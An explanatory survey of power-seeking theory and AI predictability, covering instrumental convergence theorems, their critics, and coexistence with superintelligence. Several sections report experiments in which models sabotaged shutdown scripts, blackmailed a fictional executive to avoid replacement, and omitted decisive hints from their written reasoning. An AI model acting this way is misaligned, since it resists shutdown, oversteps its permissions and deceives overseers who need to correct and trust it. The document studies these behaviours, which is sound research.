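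Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, and the right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three others. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there forever. We don't know the agent's goal, so we draw the reward for each end state independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and give the junction no reward. The average reward is 0.5 for the left end state and 0.75 for the best of the three on the right. These averages are also the POWER of the left end state and of the junction. A patient agent heads for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be that one, so the agent takes the right branch for three quarters of the possible goals.

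Turner and colleagues do without the uniform draws by taking any assignment of rewards and considering every way of shuffling it among the states. If one end state is worth 1 and the others nothing, there are four arrangements, and the right branch is better in three of them. If three end states are worth 1 and one is worth nothing, the right branch is better in one arrangement and equally good in the other three. Their theorem for forks like this guarantees that the branch with more options is better at least as often as it is worse, but not that the tendency is strong.

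A switched-off agent stays in one state forever. If it could otherwise have settled in any of 999 other states, being switched off is the best outcome for only one random goal in a thousand. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man without its usual scoring. Under most random goals, it is better to steer away from a ghost, because a dead player can reach only the "game over" screen.

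All this concerns goals drawn at random, but developers don't choose goals that way. They reward a system for particular behaviour, and may train it to accept shutdown, so the three-in-four figure doesn't estimate what a trained system will do. Reward functions also only sometimes describe a trained agent's goals, according to a footnote in a version of the paper reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*. They roughly describe the goals of a chess program that is rewarded only for winning.

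The theorems also assume that the agent always finds the best course of action and can fully observe its world. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the first assumption and found similar tendencies in a range of decision procedures that are far from optimal. Neither paper proves that an agent seeking POWER would take it from others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when this would happen.

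### Tarsney's four senses of power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more general framework. Agents move through decision trees in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. An agent's strategy determines the probability of each final outcome. An agent has more power when the strategies available to it can produce a wider range of sets of probabilities.

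Tarsney then imagines an agent whose goal we know nothing about, except that it prefers some outcomes to others. Every outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most, and no goal is ruled out. This "random agent" chooses whatever gives it the best result on average, and picks at random when two choices are equally good. Tarsney distinguishes four senses in which one position can give more power than another.

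| Sense of power | What A offers compared with B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every option that B offers, and at least one more | Chooses A more often than B |
| Interiority | B's options, widened in every direction | Almost certainly chooses A |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after swapping the names of some outcomes | Chooses A at least as often as B |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after swapping the names of some outcomes | Chooses A more often than B |

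Suppose option B lets an agent choose between a tent and a cabin, while option A offers both of those and a houseboat. A third of random agents like the houseboat best and choose A. The others can get their favourite either way, so they toss a coin between A and B. Overall, agents choose A two times in three.

Interiority is more like having more money. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In position B, the agent can give any one of them a 40% chance and the others 30% each. In position A, it can give any one a 60% chance and the others 20% each. Any agent that prefers some outcome to another does better in A, and will even take a risk to get there. If it values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, B is worth 0.4 to it and A is worth 0.6, so it would try for A as long as the risk of ending up with nothing was below one in three.

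Both of these require A to offer everything that B offers, which is rare in practice because most choices rule something out. Tarsney therefore allows outcomes to be swapped in the comparison, so that an agent who can choose between a tent and a cabin has more power than one who can only have a houseboat. This covers many more cases but predicts less. In one of his examples, an agent can go up or down. Going up gives outcome 1 a chance of 1/2 and outcome 2 a chance of 1/3. Going down lets the agent choose between chances of 1/3 and 1/2 for outcomes 1 and 2, or 1/6 and 2/3. Outcome 3 always has a chance of 1/6. Going down gives more power in the sense of permuted inclusion, because it offers the same chances as going up with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus another option. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 goes up and every agent that prefers outcome 2 goes down, and this would be true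 even without the extra option.

### Why free information never removes an option

Tarsney's framework connects power with knowledge. An agent that learns something before it acts keeps every option it had without the information, because it can always ignore what it learned. It may also gain new options, because it can act differently depending on what it learned.

Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes. Someone who knows nothing about where it is has a 50% chance of finding it. If a friend who is right 75% of the time tells her which box it is in, she can raise her chance to 75% by following the tip, lower it to 25% by doing the opposite, or keep it at 50% by ignoring the tip. The tip would be useful to both a thief and a charity worker. This is closely related to a theorem by I. J. Good, which shows that free information never makes a rational agent expect to do worse.

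Survival works in much the same way, with a little idealisation. A surviving agent can choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, so surviving leaves an agent with at least as many options.

The result about information assumes that the information is free and that nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. Gallow describes a case where someone does react. A superintelligence called Sia, who wants only paperclips, will soon be able to give us one paperclip. Yesterday we analysed her program, and if we predicted that she would give it, we put 100 paperclips in her account. Our predictions are never wrong. Unless she pays us 90 paperclips now, we will tell her what we predicted. Once she knows, she gains nothing by giving us a paperclip, so she won't. We will have foreseen that and put nothing in her account.

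If she stays ignorant and reasons that her own generosity would be good evidence of a full account, she will give the paperclip and be left with nine after all her payments. So she pays 90 paperclips not to know. This can't happen in Tarsney's trees, because the chances on each branch are fixed in advance. The case is unusual for humans, but less so for a program whose developers can read its code and run it many times before releasing it.

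### How much this predicts

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can veto any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest split equally among the other nine. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the veto, which rules the disaster out, while the other position leaves about an 8% chance of it. But an agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the 25%, because a veto gives that outcome only about an 11% chance. Neither position is more powerful for both agents, so an observer who doesn't know which kind of agent it is can't predict its choice.

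Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, doesn't have this problem. Whatever an agent of the kind Tarsney considers wants, it could do no better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining something like a decisive strategic advantage. Tarsney thinks it may be relatively uninformative where even the most powerful agents can't hope for such an advantage, and where seeking power is dangerous or means giving up a quiet life. So the prediction that AI systems would seek power over everyone depends partly on whether they could get it. Someone who expects bottlenecks and rivals to keep every system in check has less reason to expect them to try.

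One agent's power, in Tarsney's sense, also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but are so meek that they would all give way if any one of them suggested something else. Each therefore has absolute power over the toppings. People start to lose power when agents want different things and won't give way.

### Gallow's objection

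Gallow also draws Sia's desires at random, but gets much weaker results. He proves that in any single decision between two acts, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. The results differ mainly because he lets her care about how she gets things. In Turner's and Tarsney's models, an agent that wants a factory is equally pleased whether it buys the factory or seizes it, while Gallow's Sia might prefer either one. Each act then leads to its own set of outcomes, so random desires favour no act in advance.

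He does find three biases. Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, give her more choices later, or preserve her present desires. Suppose she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she usually waits.

But an agent that prefers having more choices may still risk its life. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, so desires chosen at random usually favour playing, even though each round has a one in six chance of killing her.

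He agrees with Bostrom that in many cases an agent is likely to keep its desires. If Sia keeps hers, she can choose between two outcomes later, while new desires would commit her to one. If the value she places on each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has. I don't find this convincing as a prediction. When a chess robot decides whether to let someone reprogram it, it still wants to win at chess, and agreeing would be a poor way to do that.

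Whether Gallow's model or Tarsney's fits better depends on whether a system cares about its methods. Many tasks people give machines are mainly about results, which favours Tarsney's model. But developers also train systems to be honest and stay within the law, and if that training works, the systems care about how they get results. Random desires represent neither kind of system well. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Tarsney doesn't defend that claim either, but he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

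### Thorstad's objection

The argument for catastrophe needs agents that want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad thinks the theorems don't address this, because showing that power is useful, or even that agents will seek some of it, is far from enough. Money would help him with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

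He argues against counting states by imagining that developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. In the example of the fork, the single end state on the left could be replaced with nine that differ only in how many sheep the agent has counted. Nine in twelve random goals would then favour going left. If that is absurd because the nine states are really all the same, then counting states was never a good guide to what agents want. If it isn't absurd, developers can make an agent harmless by giving it a Dreamland to go to.

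This is a strong objection to the counting, but it leaves Omohundro's reasoning mostly intact. A robot that wants to win chess games won't go to Dreamland, however large it is, because there is no chess there. The case for convergence is better made for goals that require an agent to keep acting in the outside world. Many valuable jobs for AI systems involve such goals, and this version of the case doesn't depend on drawing goals at random.

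Thorstad also examines a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent can strip resources from one region of the universe to improve another. An agent that doesn't care about the region where humans live will strip it. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to grinding coffee beans without considering their welfare. The model's more interesting result is that an agent that does care about the human region will still strip it if the gain elsewhere is large enough. He replies that designers could give our region a high weight, or have the agent avoid acts that humans would judge catastrophic.

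That would work in the model, where somebody types in the weights as numbers. Developers of modern AI systems don't enter values directly. They reward and correct a system's behaviour and hope that the right values result. People disagree about whether this can be made reliable. Tarsney says it is unclear whether doing so will be hard, and Thorstad is right that the theorems don't settle the question.

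### Experiments with trained models

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether existing models would resist being shut down. They gave models simple maths problems on a computer where the models could run commands. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. A model could finish the task only by disabling the shutdown script.

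In early tests, models were told to allow the shutdown, but OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs and its codex-mini in 12 of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Without that instruction, Claude sabotaged the script in 3 runs and Gemini in 9. With other models and wordings, the sabotage rate went as high as 97%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini's written reasoning and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths problems, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting.

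The DeepMind result is good evidence that those models had no strong wish to survive for its own sake. But instrumental convergence doesn't require such a wish. A model that disables a shutdown script so that it can finish its maths problems is doing what Omohundro expected of the chess robot. The DeepMind result does support Thorstad's point about designers, since a clearer instruction was enough to remove the behaviour. However, the Palisade researchers found that models were less likely to allow shutdown when the instruction to do so was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important instructions. A simple conflict between two instructions doesn't explain that.

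In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues had models from several developers manage email at a fictional company. In the best-known version of the test, the model had a goal of serving American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models also tried blackmail when the replacement would have had the same goal, so staying in place did little to advance it.

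The researchers designed the story to leave the model few other ways of protecting itself, and they reported no known case of such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 may also have suspected a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably being evaluated. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers grouped the runs by the model's own remarks.

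Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research of this kind in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and were too quick to see human-like minds. A model that has read thousands of stories about threatened machines may simply be continuing one. The executive would be no better off, but such a model might behave quite differently in a situation that suggests another story, whereas a model protecting its goal should resist shutdown wherever it would get in the way.

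## Whether a mind with unfamiliar motives can be predicted

Predicting what anyone will do requires knowing what they want, what they believe and what means they have. A commuter who wants to get to work, believes the 8.15 train is running and has a ticket will catch it. All three are harder to learn about a mind that knows far more than people do and may want different things.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

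The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, quotes Vinge's account and uses chess to explain the difficulty. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict them all.

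Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that this limit applies to people working unaided. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue can run it on the same position and see what it plays, and AI developers can run a copy of a system before they release it. But the copy is a good guide to what the original will do only if it meets the same situations and doesn't behave differently in a test.

The weaker player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) compares this to a situation in which a friend drives you to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict each turn but is confident that they will reach the airport. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

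Arbital uses a chess example to show how much knowing a program's aim helps you predict what will happen. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. An imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it is probably a bad move picked by chance, whereas the same move from Deep Blue probably means you missed something good.

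The method fails when the observer doesn't know the mind's aim. A passenger who knows only that the driver is excellent can't predict where the car will end up. Greater ability makes this harder, because a poor driver with little petrol will finish somewhere nearby whatever he wants, while an excellent one with a full tank could finish almost anywhere. Greater ability makes the outcome easier to predict only for someone who knows the aim.

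### Its beliefs and its means

Beliefs are in one respect the easiest of the three to predict. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the power of intelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine visiting aliens, with thousands of years more science than us, estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The estimate will be wrong, but people can't predict whether it will be too high or too low. If someone thinks the aliens will guess low because they forget how light hydrogen is, the aliens can think of that too. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a mind efficient relative to ours, meaning that it makes mistakes we can't predict.

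A far better-informed mind should therefore know whatever people know, if it has had access to the same evidence. It will still not know facts it had no way to observe, such as the next roll of a die.

Being much better than people doesn't guarantee this kind of efficiency. KataGo, a program for the board game Go, plays far above the best humans. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to find its weaknesses, and discovered that KataGo often fails to detect when an opponent is slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this and, playing without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo. People could predict a blunder by a player that would normally beat them easily, although they needed a program to find the weakness.

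A mind's means are harder to predict than its goals. A castle garrison that had never heard of gunpowder could predict that its besiegers wanted to get in, and could prepare for ladders, tunnels and starvation, but not for cannon. Any list of ways a mind might reach its goal leaves out those that depend on facts the list's writers don't know, and a mind with more knowledge has more of these unlisted ways available. Arbital allows an exception for very simple, closed domains such as tic-tac-toe, but few important activities are like that.

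### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of prediction from goals in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He pointed out that people predict an alarm clock by assuming it will work as designed, without studying the physics of its parts. A chess program is too complicated for most people to predict even in that way, so they predict its moves by treating it as an agent that wants to win.

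To take this intentional stance, one assumes that the thing is rational. One works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to observe, and then what it ought to want. One then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. If this method reliably predicts something's behaviour, Dennett was willing to say that it has beliefs and desires, without requiring anything more of its internal workings.

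The difficulty is working out what an unfamiliar mind ought to want. For people and animals, Dennett started from needs such as food, comfort and survival. A machine has no comparable needs, and assuming that it is rational doesn't tell us what it wants. We can try to infer its goals from its past behaviour, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests with the example of a thermostat. A stranger who sees that a room stays at 20°C whatever the weather, while the heating goes on and off irregularly, can infer the setting.

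A prediction based on a system's goal stops being useful if the goal changes. A thermostat keeps its setting until someone turns the dial, but developers retrain AI systems every few months. A system with several drives may also balance them differently in a new situation.

The stance also works badly when there is no unified set of goals. A parliament may vote for lower taxes in the morning and higher spending in the afternoon because a different majority won each vote. No single goal explains both results, so an observer would predict the votes better by counting the factions than by assigning a goal to parliament as a whole.

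### Motives as by-products of training

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the people who train a superintelligence won't be able to say what it wants. To explain why an AI's aims might differ from the ones its developers trained it for, another supplement to their 2025 book describes a hypothetical AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up liking red barns, bright colours, smooth arm movements, its owner's approving looks, or some mixture of these. Each of these motives produces a red barn, so good results in training can't show which one the system has. The motives would lead to different behaviour only once the system was clever or powerful enough to get bright colours or approving looks in some other way.

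Their main evidence comes from animal evolution. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the book's website, describes squirrels that hoard nuts because they have an urge to. A squirrel that understood winter and wanted to leave descendants might hoard better, but it would need a much more sophisticated brain, and the urge evolved first. Our ancestors also evolved a taste for sugar and fat long before anyone understood nutrition. The taste served them well until people learned to make food much sweeter and fattier than anything in nature.

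Greater intelligence widened the gap between human wants and reproduction. Sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of genetic children, but hardly anyone tried to. Yudkowsky and Soares ran an online poll asking people whether they would pay a dollar to have one of their chromosomes in each of a million children born the next year. People have 46 chromosomes, so this is genetically equivalent to about 21,700 children. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 49% said no. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll seriously, since the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and the offer came from a "shady superbeing".

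Yudkowsky and Soares see something like the squirrel's urge in today's chatbots. When users reward a chatbot with good ratings, the ratings could equally reinforce the goal of helping people or the goal of getting them to say it helped. Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots' excessive flattery shows that training has produced more of the second goal.

In their best-known example, aliens who had studied human evolution would predict that people like fatty, sweet and salty food, such as bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but wouldn't predict ice cream. *And it was surprisingly good* describes serving this bear fat dish at a writers' retreat. Of six people who filled in a survey, three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one scored them equally. Nobody gave the bear fat less than seven out of ten. Six volunteers who were keen to try it prove very little, as the blogger says,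 but the aliens' prediction seems roughly right about taste, though it would have been wrong about what shops sell.

A commenter argues that the aliens could have predicted better by considering practical constraints as well as tastes. Cows are easier to farm than bears, and people can digest a bowl of cream more comfortably than a bowl of pure fat. Others reply that such reasoning is much easier once you know the answer. Both points seem right. Knowing how a mind came about narrows down what it might want, but a useful prediction also has to get the details right in advance. For a superintelligence, those details could include whether it has any use for people.

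### Minds made from human writing

The comparison with evolution is limited because training can use concepts that a language model already has. Squirrels had no concept of reproduction that natural selection could have turned into a desire, but a language model has read countless descriptions of kindness and honesty before developers start training it to be helpful. Developers also decide what to reward, look at the results and try again, which makes them more like dog breeders than like natural selection. Dog breeders did produce friendly animals, though their choices also had harmful side effects, such as severe breathing problems in pugs.

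Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, accepts that the space of possible minds is huge but expects AI systems to occupy only a small part of it, near humans, because people train them on human text. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), reports that models learn a great range of humanlike characters from what they read, and that later training is thought mostly to select among them rather than to give the model a wholly new goal. He thinks theorists are wrong to assume a machine with a single narrow goal. If so, one could often predict what a model will do by asking what a person with the same character would do.

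Amodei lists obsessions, laziness, deception and blackmail among the behaviours that researchers have already seen, and he doesn't conclude that the models are safe or easy to predict. Human writing contains paranoid characters, people who enjoy power and many robots that turn on their makers, and a model might come to resemble one of them. It might also take a moral idea to an extreme, for example by deciding that humans deserve extermination for eating animals. People could understand such a mind quite easily, but it would be no less dangerous.

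Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models have no goals of their own. Living things must repair and feed themselves to survive, and he thinks all their values grew out of this need. A language model doesn't maintain itself this way and takes its goals from the user's request. It also absorbs human values along with human knowledge, so in his view the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that genes spread or die out depending on what they do, whereas a model that deceives someone gains nothing for its own future.

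These are good reasons to doubt that AI systems will spontaneously develop an animal's selfishness. They are weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because the barn painter in it isn't selfish and doesn't fear death. A goal that comes from a user's request can also cause trouble, as when models disabled a shutdown script to finish their maths problems. And a model can know human values without acting on them. A model that writes convincingly as both a nurse and a murderer has learned how each would think, but this doesn't show what the model itself would do if it had the choice.

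*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the concern about alien motives has real force but is less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, especially for systems of intermediate ability. That seems reasonable. The human record is a useful guide to how a model will behave in situations that people have often written about. But it contains nothing about how a person would behave with a million copies of himself and nobody able to stop him, the situation in which a prediction would matter most.

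### Consistent answers to forced questions

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models have stable preferences. The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question many times and in both orders, because models often vary their answers.

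They then looked for a scale on which every outcome *x* has an average value *μ*(*x*) and some random variation *σ*²(*x*), such that the model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations. If two outcomes are one combined standard deviation apart, the model is expected to choose the better one 84% of the time. When such a scale fits the model's answers well, its preferences are consistent.

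Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones. They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. They concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", and that some of the values were disturbing, including cases where a model valued itself above humans.

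Later work has reproduced the consistency. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted such scales to seven newer models in four areas (religions, animals, countries and policies). The scales correctly predicted 94% of choices not used in the fitting, and the worst of the 28 fits predicted 89%. But the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

Researchers also dispute whether the questions create the preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) re-examined the finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The model ranked the countries much as before on a four-point scale with no neutral position, but it consistently valued all the lives equally when the researchers added a neutral midpoint. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depended. They did so in at least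 48% of questions about their stated preferences, and some did so every time.

These results don't show that the models have no values, since "it depends" is often the best answer to a moral question. Forced choices also have some use, because an agent that has to act can't always stay neutral. But the original experiment can't establish that a consistent ranking is a motive. A program that always chose the option that came first in the alphabet would have perfectly consistent preferences, with no cycles, even though it wanted nothing. Predicting what a system will do from its ranking requires evidence that the ranking affects its actions, and the newer work has found a gap there.

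### When errors have no pattern

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an average squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

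Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder tasks take longer, so they controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about as accurate.

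Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger of these models reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

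Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an unintended goal. Amodei says that long-term coherence increases as systems get more capable. Both can be right, because incoherence here means the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while variance falls. Suppose a model's squared bias falls from 80 to 20 and its variance from 20 to 15. Its behaviour is steadier and its total error is 65% lower, but its incoherence has risen from 20% to 43%.

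The measure also gives little information about harm that occurs only sometimes. Suppose a model should never blackmail anyone but does so in 10% of runs. With blackmail scored as 1 and its absence as 0, the average squared error is 0.1 and the squared bias is 0.01, so the behaviour counts as 90% incoherent. Yet every act of blackmail might be a well-planned attempt to reach a goal, and the measure would not distinguish it from random slips because the model doesn't do it every time.

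Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and believe that the models' training had rewarded roughly what people wanted. They worry that if training rewarded the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with that case, so the study doesn't test their argument directly. It does weaken the assumption that a capable system must have one steady goal. Averaging several answers also reduced variance, as expected, but a system acting in the world usually can't repeat an action and use the average.

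### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this is useful evidence of their motives. Researchers at Google DeepMind used it to argue that Gemini had resisted shutdown to finish a task rather than to survive. But the written reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

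In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor. If that continues, people will have to infer motives more from behaviour, which is ambiguous evidence, as in the example of the barn painter.

### Predictions that don't depend on motives

The safest predictions about an unfamiliar mind are about what it can do. A system with no connection to a bank can't empty an account there, whatever it wants. But these predictions can fail if people don't know everything the system can do, just as a garrison that didn't know about gunpowder could wrongly believe its walls were high enough to protect it.

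People can also predict that a far more knowledgeable mind will notice an opportunity or a trap that they can see themselves. The games against KataGo show that there are exceptions, but relying on finding one in time would be rash. Predictions from instrumental convergence, such as that an agent will resist being switched off, don't require knowing its particular goal, but they do assume that it has lasting goals and pursues them fairly consistently. For a system whose behaviour is mostly incoherent, an engineer's estimate of the accident rate would be more useful.

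Someone who doesn't know a mind's final goal can't predict what it would do with the resources it acquired, when it would have enough, or whether it would keep a promise that had stopped being useful. Past good behaviour is only a limited guide. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because many different motives could produce the same record.

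If a system behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, one can be about 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than 0.3% of similar cases. But a case in which people can no longer correct the system isn't similar, and nobody can safely run a real test of it.

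## What humans could expect beside far more powerful minds

No superintelligence exists yet, so anyone who describes life beside one has to assume what its motives would be and how much more powerful than humans it would be. Writers disagree about what humans could expect mostly because they make different assumptions about these.

### Gorillas and anthills

Bostrom compared humans with gorillas to show how much power better brains can bring. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the same comparison to ask why we would end up in a better position than the gorillas if we create entities substantially more intelligent than ourselves (You On AI Field Guide, *Stuart Russell*).

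Gorillas have had no say in how humans have harmed or protected them. Both species are critically endangered because of hunting, disease and the clearing of forest for farms and mines, though most of the farmers and miners have nothing against gorillas. Mountain gorillas have recovered to more than a thousand since the 1980s because governments protect them and tourists pay to see them.

This answer assumes an enormous gap in power and a mind whose goals leave humans out, but it doesn't require hostility. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the most important concern is that a superintelligence would harm people as a by-product, for instance by using up resources they need. They cite Stephen Hawking's example of someone running a hydroelectric project who bears ants no malice but floods an anthill that is in the way.

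The best objection to the gorilla comparison is that people design AI systems, whereas the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line "by pure chance" (Campanella, 2024). People choose what to train an AI system to do, can test it while it is still weak, and can decide not to build it.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) accepts that people have this influence and thinks the danger comes from it. He argues that a very capable machine and a person who can't state her wishes completely and correctly are enough for a catastrophe, and points out that in stories about genies, the third wish is always to undo the first two. In his view, the machine doesn't need to spontaneously develop its own aims.

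His remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 10% chance of being worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 7. If it asks first, and she knows which case it is, she will stop the harmful action and the expected value rises to 9. For the same reason, the machine has a motive to let her switch it off.

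That motive disappears if the machine becomes certain of what she wants, or decides that it is a better judge than she is. A mind with far more knowledge might be right about that in many cases. Developers also don't build today's language models this way. So people have an advantage that gorillas never had, but it depends on how well they can give a machine the motives they intend.

### What trade can and cannot secure

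Even if AI serves people well, Russell expects competition for some resources. He calculates that giving everyone on Earth what Americans would consider a respectable standard of living would take an almost tenfold increase in world output. He thinks general-purpose AI could achieve this with existing technology, but that land and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive.

People who expect humans and AI to coexist often appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. For example, an AI and a person could both gain from trading machine parts for reports, even if the AI were better at producing both.

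| | Parts in an hour | Reports in an hour | Parts given up for each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a person can make one part or write one report in an hour, while an AI can make a thousand parts or write a hundred reports. The AI gives up ten parts for each report it writes, and the person gives up only one. If they trade at five parts per report, the person can write reports and get five parts an hour instead of making one, and the AI gives up five parts for each report instead of ten. Any rate between one and ten parts per report leaves both better off.

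This answer can hold even if the gap in ability is huge and the AI is not kind. But it assumes that the AI would rather buy from people than take what they have, or is too weak to take it.

The AI also gains very little. It saves five parts on each report, which it could make in 18 seconds. If explaining the task and checking the person's work together take longer than that, the AI is better off writing the report itself.

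The main objection is that a person needs land and energy to stay alive, and an AI could use them for something else. If that land and energy are worth more than five parts an hour in other uses, a person who has to rent them can't earn enough to do so by writing reports at this price. If they are worth more than ten, no price helps, because the AI will never pay more for a report than it would lose by writing one itself. Both sides gain from trade, but one may still have too little to live on.

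Comparing energy use shows how large this problem could be. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, twice as many as she could have made herself. But the AI could have made 2,000 hamburgers with the 10,000 joules she used.

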